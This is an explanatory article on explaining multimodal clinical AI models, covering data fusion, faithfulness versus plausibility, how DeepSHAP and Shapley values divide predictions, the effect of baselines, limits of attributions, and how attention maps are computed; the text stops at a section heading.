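# Explaining clinical AI models that combine images, records and other data, and whether medicine needs such explanations more than other fields

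## Clinical models that combine several kinds of data, and what it means to explain them

A multimodal clinical model is a machine-learning system that makes one prediction about a patient from two or more kinds of data, such as a brain scan and a table of laboratory values. Researchers build these models to diagnose disease, estimate the risk of a future event or forecast how fast an illness will progress. Many are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of internal settings adjusted automatically during training. A clinician who receives a risk of 62% cannot tell from those settings why it is not 30%. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to supply the reasons. Its most common products in medicine are attributions, which are numbers for how much each input moved a prediction up or down, and heatmaps, which are coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that supposedly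 had the most influence. Clinicians, computer scientists and lawmakers disagree on how much to demand of such explanations in medicine, partly because they disagree on whether the tools correctly identify what a model used.

### Modalities and fusion

A modality is one kind of data about a patient. Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026), in *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, point out that modalities differ in mathematical form as well as medical content: an image is a grid of brightness values, a clinical note is a sequence of words, laboratory results are a short list of numbers, and a heart tracing is a series of measurements over time.

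A 74-year-old woman might come to a memory clinic because her family has noticed that she repeats herself. The clinic would have an MRI scan of her brain, her scores on a set of cognitive tests, and her genotype for APOE, a gene whose ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Her doctors would want to know how likely she is to develop dementia in the next few years. These three kinds of data, or modalities, differ greatly in size. Each scan in the dementia study *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, 2026) measured 91 by 109 by 91 volume elements, or just over 900,000 numbers. The count of ε4 copies is a single number, which can be zero, one or two.

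Fusion is the step at which the model combines its modalities, and it can happen at three points.

In early fusion, developers join the inputs before any model has learned from them. For the memory-clinic patient, software might measure the volumes of a few dozen brain regions on the MRI, add the test scores and the ε4 count, and pass the combined list to one model.

Intermediate fusion uses a separate network to condense each modality's raw data into a list of learned features, then joins the lists. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a Y-shaped model this way, using data from 950 people whose brains pathologists had examined after death. One arm processes the scan with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect patterns. The other arm passes age, sex, diagnosis and APOE genotype through three ordinary network layers. Further layers then use the joined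 features from both arms to predict six kinds of brain pathology.

In late fusion, separate models for the scan, the tests and the genotype each produce a probability, and a rule such as a weighted average or majority vote combines them.

Authors use these labels differently. Sruthy and Navamani (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review of 76 studies, use "early fusion" to mean joining learned features, which others call intermediate fusion, so a reader has to check what a given paper joined and when. They also describe a trade-off between coping with missing data and learning how different kinds of data interact. With late fusion, if the patient cannot have an MRI, the other two models still give an estimate. But because each model works alone, the system cannot learn that a finding on the scan means something different in a carrier of ε4. Models that join the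 data sooner can learn such relations, but they usually need every modality to be present.

Clinical models combine several kinds of data because doctors do so themselves and because it tends to improve accuracy. *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging* (Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 87% of radiologists said that clinical information significantly affects how they read an image. *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (Yu, Mulholland and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that multimodal models consistently outperformed models that used one kind of data. The size of that advantage is less certain, since the review rated 61% of the studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients. The fusion model in *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia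 assessment* (2022) matched neurologists from several institutions on simulated cases.

### Why the combined model is opaque

A convolutional network with hundreds of thousands of inputs would be hard to follow even on its own. Its learned features are unlabelled and may not correspond to anything a neurologist would recognise, such as a shrunken hippocampus (a brain structure central to memory). Fusing several kinds of data makes the model harder still to follow, because its output may depend on combinations of features across them.

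Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 20% when average values replace both her scan and her genotype. Using her real scan alone raises the estimate to 30%, using her real genotype alone raises it to 25%, and using both raises it to 50%. The scan alone adds 10 percentage points and the genotype alone adds 5, so the remaining 15 appear only when the model has both. An explanation that gives each modality a single number must divide those 15 points by a rule that comes from the explanation method, and another method may divide them differently.

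### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a particular woman received a risk of 50%. A global explanation covers how the model behaves across many patients. *Predicting long-term progression of Alzheimer's disease using a multimodal deep learning model* (2024) gives a global explanation of a model that used MRI, clinical and genetic data. The researchers added up the attributions for each group of features and got 58.5 for clinical features, 50.1 for genetic ones, 10.3 for imaging, and 21.8 for terms that combined imaging with clinical data. Imaging alone therefore made up about 7% of the total. A doctor could not infer from this that the scan hardly mattered for a particular patient, since an unusual scan may dominate one prediction even if the model mostly relies on other data. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) argues that clinicians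 have use for both types of explanation because they justify their own diagnoses and treatments in both ways.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation, run on a trained model that was not designed to be understood. A self-explaining model doesn't need this calculation, because its own structure shows how the inputs lead to the output. A simple example for the memory clinic would be a score that adds points for each ε4 copy, for poor word recall and for a small hippocampus. The doctor can add up the points and see how much each finding contributed to the total. Linear models, shallow decision trees and rule lists are also self-explaining, as are some neural networks that compare a new image with stored typical examples.

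Much of the literature calls the second group "interpretable" and reserves "explainable" for the first, but usage varies. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) treats explainability as the broader idea, which includes bias, fairness and users' needs. Other authors treat the two words as synonyms.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. The paper is about language-processing models, but its terms have spread well beyond that field.

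A well-known failure in radiology shows the difference between a plausible explanation and an accurate one. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) recounts how networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays picked up hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the images and used them as a proxy for how common the disease was at each hospital. If a heatmap for such a network highlighted the cloudy area in the lung, a radiologist would find it entirely reasonable, but it would be false because it would hide the network's reliance on the token. A heatmap highlighting the token would look absurd, but it would be more valuable because it would expose the fault.

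Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show how hard it is to detect an unfaithful explanation by watching users. A system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered, but it actually highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others. Their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Better decisions therefore do not establish that an explanation is faithful. Neither does the approval of experts, because experts who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

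The remaining step is to test the explanation against the model. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on a few assumptions. Some tests assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Others assume that similar patients with similar predictions should receive similar explanations. A third group erases inputs. If a heatmap ranks the patient's hippocampus as the most important region, a researcher can blank out the hippocampus and run the model again. If the predicted risk does not change, the researcher concludes that the heatmap was wrong. None of these assumptions is secure. Two models can plausibly make the same predictions through different reasoning, and erasing one region at a time assumes that regions contribute independently, which is false for a model that responds to combinations of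 regions.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think it futile to ask whether a method is completely faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some input. They call for measures of how faithful a method is, so that researchers can say whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of patient. The field has not settled on such measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results.

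Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that even when a model is designed to explain itself, its interpretability is a claim to verify like any other. Experiments have cast doubt, for example, on researchers' earlier view that attention, the weights a transformer network uses to combine information from its inputs, is a built-in explanation.

### How researchers use the tools now

The choice of explanation method usually depends on the type of data. For tables, researchers usually use SHAP, a family of methods that divides a prediction among its inputs using a rule from game theory. DeepSHAP is a fast version for neural networks. For images, they mostly use heatmaps, most often from Grad-CAM, which computes them from the inner layers of a convolutional network, or they display attention weights. Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed 36 healthcare studies, of which 21 used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM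 and about 11 used LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case.

The largest recent count is *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Filos and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 (82.2%) used only post hoc methods, 21 (5.7%) used only models that were interpretable by design, and the rest used both. Among the studies that used only post hoc methods, 163 used visual methods such as heatmaps and 111 used feature attributions such as SHAP. The choice of method varied with the type of scan. Grad-CAM appeared in 19 of 46 mammography studies and SHAP in 3, while 50 of 139 CT studies used SHAP and 29 used Grad-CAM.

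These figures come from papers that set out to explain their models, so they cannot show how common explanation is in general. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) included studies whether or not they explained their models, and only 40 of its 213 studies used any explanation method.

Researchers usually explain each modality of a multimodal model separately. *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* (2026) is typical. It uses a variant of Grad-CAM to mark regions of the image and SHAP to rank clinical variables such as age and tumour stage. Both outputs may look sensible, but they don't show how much the image influenced the result relative to the clinical variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied SHAP to a model that used only tabular data, and six methods, including SHAP, to a model that used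 only the scan. They didn't explain the Y-shaped model, which combined both kinds of data and was closest to what the memory clinic would want, because they saw no accurate way to attribute influence across its merged streams.

Limited software support is part of the reason. Of 15 explanation toolkits that Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues compared at the end of 2023, only Captum explicitly supported processing different data types together. Some transformers mix all their modalities in the same layers, so their attention may reflect some of the interactions between modalities. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, found that attention was the most common basis for explaining multimodal attention-based models, but that it often failed to capture the full range of these interactions.

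These explanations are popular, but the checks on them are weak. In the cancer-imaging review, 193 of the 371 studies reported some validation of their explanations. In 104 of these, the validation was mainly feedback from experts or users, typically on whether the explanation seemed plausible. Ten relied on quantitative metrics, most of which measured the model's accuracy rather than the quality of the explanation. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* (2026) reports that none of the bone-disease studies it covers measured faithfulness.

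Outsiders can rarely fill the gap, because only 65 of the cancer-imaging studies (17.5%) shared their code. Few studies (45, or 12.1%) reported full or partial integration of their models into a decision support system, the software through which clinicians would see the output. That share rose from 6.4% of the studies published up to 2023 to 17% of those from 2024.

Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial from Oxford, found much the same in 97 studies of clinical risk prediction from 2019 to 2024. SHAP with decision-tree ensembles was the most popular method for tabular health records, and attention and Grad-CAM-type heatmaps were common in imaging. Only a minority of the studies involved clinicians in validation, and few consistently reported how far raters agreed or whether results differed between patient groups. The tutorial proposes three levels of evidence. At the minimum,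 an explanation should agree with medical knowledge and pass expert review. Researchers should next measure its effect on the accuracy, speed and confidence of decisions, and finally study its use and outcomes in the clinic. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, both parts of the minimum concern plausibility, so a model that relied on metal tokens could meet them if its heatmaps fell on the lungs.

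### Three views of what medicine should ask for

Some argue that developers must explain their models because doctors have to answer for their decisions and so need reasons as well as predictions. Others argue that patients gain more from rigorous testing of whether a model works than from explanations that may themselves be wrong. A third view is that medicine should avoid this problem by using, wherever possible, models whose own structure a doctor can follow.

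## How DeepSHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

Whether to explain, test or simplify clinical models depends partly on what the explanation tools compute. DeepSHAP divides a neural network's prediction among its inputs using the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a reward among people who earned it together, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Computing exact Shapley values for a large network would take far too long, so DeepSHAP approximates them by working backwards through the network's layers. Its results also depend on whom the software compares the patient with.

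### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce Shapley values with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, the amount the profit rises when one of them arrives depends on who is already there. Her fair share is therefore the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival. In a clinical model, the inputs correspond to the employees and the prediction to the profit.

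The memory-clinic patient described earlier had an estimated risk of 20% with average values in place of her scan and genotype, 30% with her scan alone, 25% with her genotype alone and 50% with both. The scan adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after the genotype, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 17.5. The genotype adds either 5 or 20, which averages to 12.5. Together, the two values account for the 30-point rise from 20% to 50%. Each includes half of the 15 points that appear only when both inputs are present.

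For a model with n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is input i's share of the prediction, S is a set of other inputs, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when given only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set.

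Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. They considered explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number per input, and proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** an absent input receives zero.
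- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in simple invented cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Cough has the same value. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This supports the rule as a way of sharing credit in a model that people already understand, but it is not evidence about networks that nobody understands.

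Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as inputs are added, because each input can be present or absent, so n inputs form 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty laboratory values give about a million combinations, a table of 79 health measurements gives about 6 × 10²³, and a brain scan with 900,000 volume elements gives a number with more than 270,000 digits. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows.

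KernelSHAP and similar methods avoid trying every combination of inputs by taking a random sample of them. They work with any model, but they are slow and their answers vary from run to run. Other methods use the structure of a particular type of model. For decision trees, they can give exact Shapley values quickly. For ordinary neural networks, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are fast and give the same answer every time. However, in a 2022 review, Chen and colleagues class both as biased, meaning they have a systematic error that repeating the calculation would not remove.

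### DeepLIFT: passing differences back through the layers

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) to fix a fault in simpler techniques. Suppose a model's output reaches its maximum of 1 when a patient has either of two warning signs, and this patient has both. Removing one sign does not change the output, and neither does a small change in its value. A technique that relies on such changes would therefore give both signs zero credit, although together they produced the whole result.

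DeepLIFT avoids this by comparing the patient's data with a reference input, or baseline. It runs the network on each and records how much each neuron's value differs. It then divides the difference in the output among the neurons in the layer before, divides their shares among the neurons in the layer before that, and so on back to the inputs. At every layer, the shares add up to the full difference in the output.

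The calculation uses multipliers. A multiplier is the contribution of a neuron's change to a later neuron's change, divided by the size of the first change:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

To connect an input x to an output z through a layer of neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, the software multiplies along each path and adds the results:

m(x→z) = Σ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z)

This rule, called the chain rule for multipliers, resembles the chain rule of calculus, but it uses the whole difference between patient and baseline instead of an infinitely small change. One backward pass gives the multipliers for all the inputs. Multiplying each input's multiplier by that input's difference from baseline gives its attribution.

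If a neuron only adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier for each input is its weight. Most neurons also apply a non-linear step to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sets the multiplier for that step to the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input.

For example, suppose a model takes an imaging score x₁ and a clinical score x₂. It adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, so its output is f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is 2 for a patient with scores (2, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

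The exact Shapley values come from the two possible orders:

- If the imaging score comes first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the clinical score then raises it to 2. Each adds 1.
- If the clinical score comes first, the output stays at 0, because 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The imaging score then adds 2.

The averages are 1.5 for imaging and 0.5 for the clinical score.

Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier is 2/3, because the output changes by 2 while the sum inside the brackets changes by 3, from −1 for the baseline to 2 for the patient. The imaging score changed by 2 and receives 1.33, while the clinical score changed by 1 and receives 0.67. These also add up to 2, but the division is different because the Rescale rule shares the output in proportion to how far each score moved. It does not account for the fact that the clinical score could not have crossed the threshold alone.

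The error can be larger when a model's output depends on two findings being present together. Suppose a patient has an imaging score of 3 and a clinical score of 2, and the output is the smaller of the two. The exact Shapley values are 1 and 1, because either score alone would leave the output at 0. Shrikumar and colleagues show that for a network that computes this minimum, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller score, so the scan would appear irrelevant.

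They proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately. In this case it gives the correct values, 1 and 1. It would not improve the result for the patient with scores (2, 1), because both of her scores contribute positively.

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the rules on simulated DNA, where they knew the right answer. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained two particular patterns together. The Rescale rule occasionally missed the relevance of one pattern, and using RevealCancel in the network's final layers corrected this.

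A reader also needs to know the units of an attribution. Networks usually calculate an unbounded score, called a logit or log-odds, and then convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues often prefer to explain the logit because, near the top of the probability scale, a strong input can receive less credit just because another strong input is present. The drawback is that the effect of a 0.8 log-odds attribution on the probability depends on the patient's starting probability, so it can't be read as 0.8 percentage points.

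### From one baseline to many

Lundberg and Lee combined DeepLIFT with Shapley values in 2017 and called the result Deep SHAP. Their version compared each patient with a single baseline, the average value of every input. This works for a linear model, in which each input adds a fixed amount per unit. For other models it can give the wrong answer, because a model's output for an average patient usually differs from its average output across real patients.

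Chen, Lundberg and Lee corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019). They proved that one should calculate Shapley values against each baseline person separately and then average the results. DeepSHAP now does this, using DeepLIFT's fast estimate for each comparison.

Suppose the baseline group for the patient with scores (2, 1) contains two people, with scores (0, 0) and (1, 0). When the patient is compared with the second person, the output again rises from 0 to 2, but the sum inside the brackets also rises from 0 to 2 and is never negative. The multiplier is therefore 1, and both methods assign a contribution of 1 to each score.

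| Baseline | Exact Shapley values (imaging, clinical) | Rescale rule (imaging, clinical) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.50, 0.50 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Average of the two | 1.25, 0.75 | 1.17, 0.83 |

DeepSHAP therefore assigns 1.17 and 0.83 to the two inputs. The 2017 version would have used one average person with scores (0.5, 0) and assigned 1.2 and 0.8. Averaging over more people makes the comparison more representative, but it does not remove the error from the Rescale rule.

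Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed how the choice of baseline affects explanations of a network that classified photographs. With an all-black image as the baseline, dark parts of the picture received very little credit because they barely differed from it. Important dark areas received substantial credit when 1,000 random training images were used as baselines instead. The bias from a black baseline could also matter in radiology, because the air around a collapsed lung looks dark on a chest X-ray.

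DeepSHAP's main advantage is speed. In the 2021 experiments, it was at least ten times faster than sampling-based methods. To test the rankings, the researchers masked the inputs that each method rated most important and measured how the output changed. DeepSHAP generally performed about as well as the best of the slower methods. Chen and colleagues also cite Sixt and colleagues, who found that many backward-pass methods ignore what a network's later layers have learned, but that DeepLIFT does not.

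However, two networks that give identical predictions for every patient can receive different DeepSHAP attributions if their internal structure differs. Chen and colleagues, who developed DeepSHAP, therefore recommend it mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to run a more exact method to completion or use an interpretable model. This advice is close to the view that medicine should use models whose structure a doctor can follow.

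### The baseline sets the question

In the two-score example, the person with scores (0, 0) might be healthy, and the person with scores (1, 0) might be a patient of the same age with some shrinkage of the brain. When DeepSHAP compares the patient being explained with the healthy person, her scan appears more important than her clinical score, but when it compares her with the similar patient, the two matter equally. Both results can be correct because each explains how her prediction differs from a different person's.

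In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues used data from a US health survey to train a network to predict death within 15 years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex had a large influence when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex had no influence and his age had less, while his physical activity became much more important because he was more active than most men of his age. In the 2019 paper, a 67-year-old man had a high predicted risk because of his age and sex when he was compared with everyone, but he might have had no cause for concern when compared with men over 60.

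Chen and colleagues suggest grouping people by important characteristics that they cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each patient with her group. The attributions then focus on how she differs from her peers, including in ways she may be able to change. This helps a doctor who wants to know why one 74-year-old has a higher risk than another. It would be less useful to an auditor, because a model's heavy reliance on sex would almost disappear from the explanations.

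A careless baseline can make attributions depend on how researchers coded the data. The 2022 review describes a model that uses height, weight and sex, with a baseline in which every input is zero. If the data code men as 0, a male patient's sex receives an attribution of zero. If the data code men as 1, it receives −10, although his prediction is identical. The review therefore recommends that researchers always report their baseline and how they calculated the attributions.

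### Correlated inputs and impossible patients

Calculating Shapley values requires a model's output when some inputs are missing, but most models cannot run without all their inputs. DeepSHAP's version of the Shapley value replaces the missing inputs with a baseline person's values, whether or not they are consistent with the rest. Suppose a patient is 1.60 metres tall, weighs 90 kilograms and has a body mass index (BMI) of 35. If the baseline person weighs 50 kilograms, some combinations will pair that weight with the patient's height and BMI, which is physically impossible. For a brain scan, the combinations are images that take some volume elements from the patient's brain and the rest from the baseline person's.

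A model has never learned from such cases, so its output for them may be meaningless. With the Rescale rule, DeepSHAP runs the network only on the real patient and the real baseline people, not on these impossible combinations. But the Shapley values it approximates are averages over those combinations, so a more accurate version of DeepSHAP would have the same problem. Choosing baseline people who resemble the patient may reduce it.

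The alternative is to fill the gaps only with values that are plausible given what is known about the patient. If her weight is 90 kilograms, the calculation uses only BMIs that fit that weight. Researchers call the results conditional Shapley values, and DeepSHAP's values marginal. The drawback of conditional values is that they spread credit among correlated inputs even if the model uses only one of them. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues cites a mortality model that did not use BMI as an input. BMI still received high importance because it was correlated with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure.

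Critics have called it a weakness that the same model and patient can have two sets of Shapley values. The review argues that many other explanation methods face the same difficulty when inputs are correlated, that linear model coefficients raise similar problems, and that both kinds of Shapley values are useful. Marginal values suit a developer who wants to know which inputs a model uses in its calculation. Conditional values can help an auditor who suspects that a model is using other inputs as proxies for race or sex.

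For a neural network, the choice often depends on which methods are available. Conditional values require estimating what the unknown inputs could plausibly be for every combination of known inputs, and even a large dataset may contain almost nobody who matches a patient exactly. In 2022 the reviewers knew of no method designed specifically to estimate conditional values for deep networks.

### What attributions cannot reveal

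Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise an objection that would apply even if DeepSHAP calculated marginal Shapley values perfectly. They ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the prediction would change if an input changed. A doctor might want to know whether the predicted risk would fall if a patient's blood pressure were lower.

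Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

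Suppose two models predict risk from blood pressure alone. Both predict a risk of 10% at the baseline pressure of 120 and 30% at the patient's pressure of 160. In model A the risk rises steadily. In model B it rises to 40% at a pressure of 150 and then falls. Because blood pressure is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be 20 percentage points in both models. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a slightly lower pressure would reduce the patient's predicted risk, as in model A, or increase it, as in model B.

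Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any two ways in which a model might behave near a patient's value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one of each kind with the same attribution. They express the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between the two behaviours. Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects one behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it recognises the other, each measured for the least favourable model. The theorem states that:

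specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test has a sensitivity of 80%, its specificity can be at most 20%. Random guessing does as well.

In the invented sickness score, fever has a positive Shapley value of 1 for the patient with fever and cough, but her score would rise from 2 to 5 if the fever went away. Reducing an input with a positive attribution therefore may not reduce the prediction, and changing an input with a zero attribution may still affect it.

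The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work correctly. It also concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for real networks than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed individual inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had correctly indicated the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the patient's own values, sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, although the test treated single pixels as inputs, whereas radiologists care about whole regions.

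Defenders of Shapley values can answer that they were meant to divide up the difference between the model's predictions for a patient and a baseline, not to predict the effect of a small change. The 2022 review, which came out before the theorem, makes the related point that marginal values are useful for finding out which inputs a model uses. This is partly right. An input that the model ignores has an exact marginal Shapley value of zero, so any other value proves that the model uses the input somewhere. But an input that the model does use can also have a value of zero, because its positive and negative effects can cancel out. The masking experiments with DeepSHAP also suggest that its rankings contain information about what happens when a baseline value replaces an input.

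Under this defence, a SHAP value can help a clinician explain why a patient's predicted risk differs from that of a comparison group, but it does not show what to change. To answer questions about change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input, rerunning the model many times and looking at the results.

### Use in intensive care and cancer

In *ISeeU*, an early clinical example, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2019) trained a convolutional network to predict deaths in intensive care. They used records of 22,413 patients from a Boston hospital, with 22 measurements for each of the first 48 hours. About 87% of the time, the network gave a patient who died a higher predicted risk than a patient who survived. To explain its predictions, they used DeepLIFT with one baseline, the average patient, as Lundberg and Lee had proposed. The correction that replaced this approach came out the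 same year.

The network predicted a 58% chance of death for one 20-year-old patient, who died. Low scores for consciousness counted strongly towards death, and the patient's age counted strongly towards survival. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez found this sensible. But age counted so strongly because DeepSHAP compared the patient with a typical intensive-care patient, and the average age in the dataset was 64. If it had compared the patient with other 20-year-olds, age would have counted for little or nothing.

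Other results were harder to interpret. Admission to intensive care after surgery counted towards survival, while the surgery being unplanned counted towards death. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez warn against reading these separately, because they describe a single medical circumstance. The network also received fixed facts, such as age, once for every hour, and the attributions for the same fact differed between hours and sometimes changed sign. A patient's age means the same thing medically at hour 10 and hour 30, so at least some of this variation reflected the network's design. The researchers judged the explanations by whether they made medical sense, which is a test of plausibility.

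*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (Rugolon, Randl and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, went further by testing faithfulness. It used hospital records to predict whether a patient's cancer would spread within about a month. The study included 743 patients with breast cancer, 387 with colon, 870 with lung and 1,890 with prostate cancer. Its model used no images but combined four other modalities: fixed facts such as age and other diagnoses, monthly laboratory results, monthly prescriptions, and up to 20 clinical notes.

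The network used intermediate fusion, with recurrent layers that processed prescriptions, results and notes in sequence. Shrikumar and colleagues had left applying DeepLIFT to recurrent networks as an open question. Rugolon and colleagues instead used a form of SHAP that hides parts of the input and measures how the prediction changes. The software accepted only one row of numbers, so they joined all the data into one sequence, using infinity to separate modalities and minus infinity to separate time points. Each word fragment in a note and each monthly value could then receive its own attribution.

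When added up by modality, the attributions were largest for notes in colon and lung cancer, for fixed facts in breast cancer, and for prescriptions in prostate cancer. They varied considerably from patient to patient.

They then checked these rankings by masking inputs step by step. If SHAP had ranked the inputs correctly, masking the most important ones first should change the prediction sooner than masking the least important ones first. It did for colon, lung and prostate cancer, but for breast cancer the order made almost no difference. Rugolon and colleagues concluded that the explanations had "at least moderate faithfulness", and suggested that the breast-cancer model drew on information spread evenly across many inputs. A ranking that failed to identify the important inputs would also produce the breast-cancer result. The masking used the same codes that stand for missing data, so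 the check partly measured how the model responds when a medical test hasn't been ordered.

Another check was done without SHAP. The notes mattered so much for lung and colon cancer that the researchers wondered whether the model was just picking out places where a doctor had already mentioned metastasis. They removed every sentence containing the word "metastasis" or a code for tumour stage and ran the model again. For colon cancer, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.786 to 0.715. The scores for breast and lung cancer did not change, possibly because the test patients' notes contained no such sentences. When the researchers rotated which patients were used for testing, the colon score fell only from 0.633 to 0.613.

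## How attention maps and image heatmaps are made, and what they show

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models and many recent image models, computes attention weights while making a prediction. Because these weights don't require a separate calculation on the finished model, as SHAP values do, many researchers have treated them as a ready-made explanation. An attention map displays the weights over the words of a clinical note or the regions of a scan. For convolutional networks, researchers more often produce a Grad-CAM heatmap. Both displays can highlight parts of the input that had little effect on the prediction.

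### Queries, keys and values

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as word fragments, square patches of an image or single laboratory values. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer updates every token with information from the others. To do this, the layer computes three new vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the formula:

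Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

To update one token, the layer goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token.
2. It divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, to stop them from becoming too large.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. They are all positive and add up to 1.
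4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a model reads two patches of the memory-clinic patient's scan, one from the background and one containing her hippocampus. Their scores after step 2 are 1.39 and 0. Since e^1.39 is about 4 and e^0 is 1, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5, or 0.8 and 0.2. An attention map would show the background as four times as important as the hippocampus.

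But each patch's contribution to the result is its attention weight multiplied by its value. If the background patch has a value of 0.1, it adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the hippocampus patch has a value of 2, it adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. The hippocampus patch then supplies 83% of the result, although it receives only 20% of the attention.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this effect in BERT, a widely used language model. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to the markers that separate passages of text, but that changing those weights barely affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each vector after weighting and found that the markers contributed little, because the tokens with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors before weighting. The rank correlation between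 weight and this unweighted length was −0.69 for the markers but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Weights are therefore most misleading for tokens that receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

Even the length of a vector is an imperfect measure, because later layers may not use the information in the vector. Researchers must also choose which weights to display. The version of BERT in this study has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of weights called heads, so every input produces 144 attention maps.

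### Attention between an image and a table

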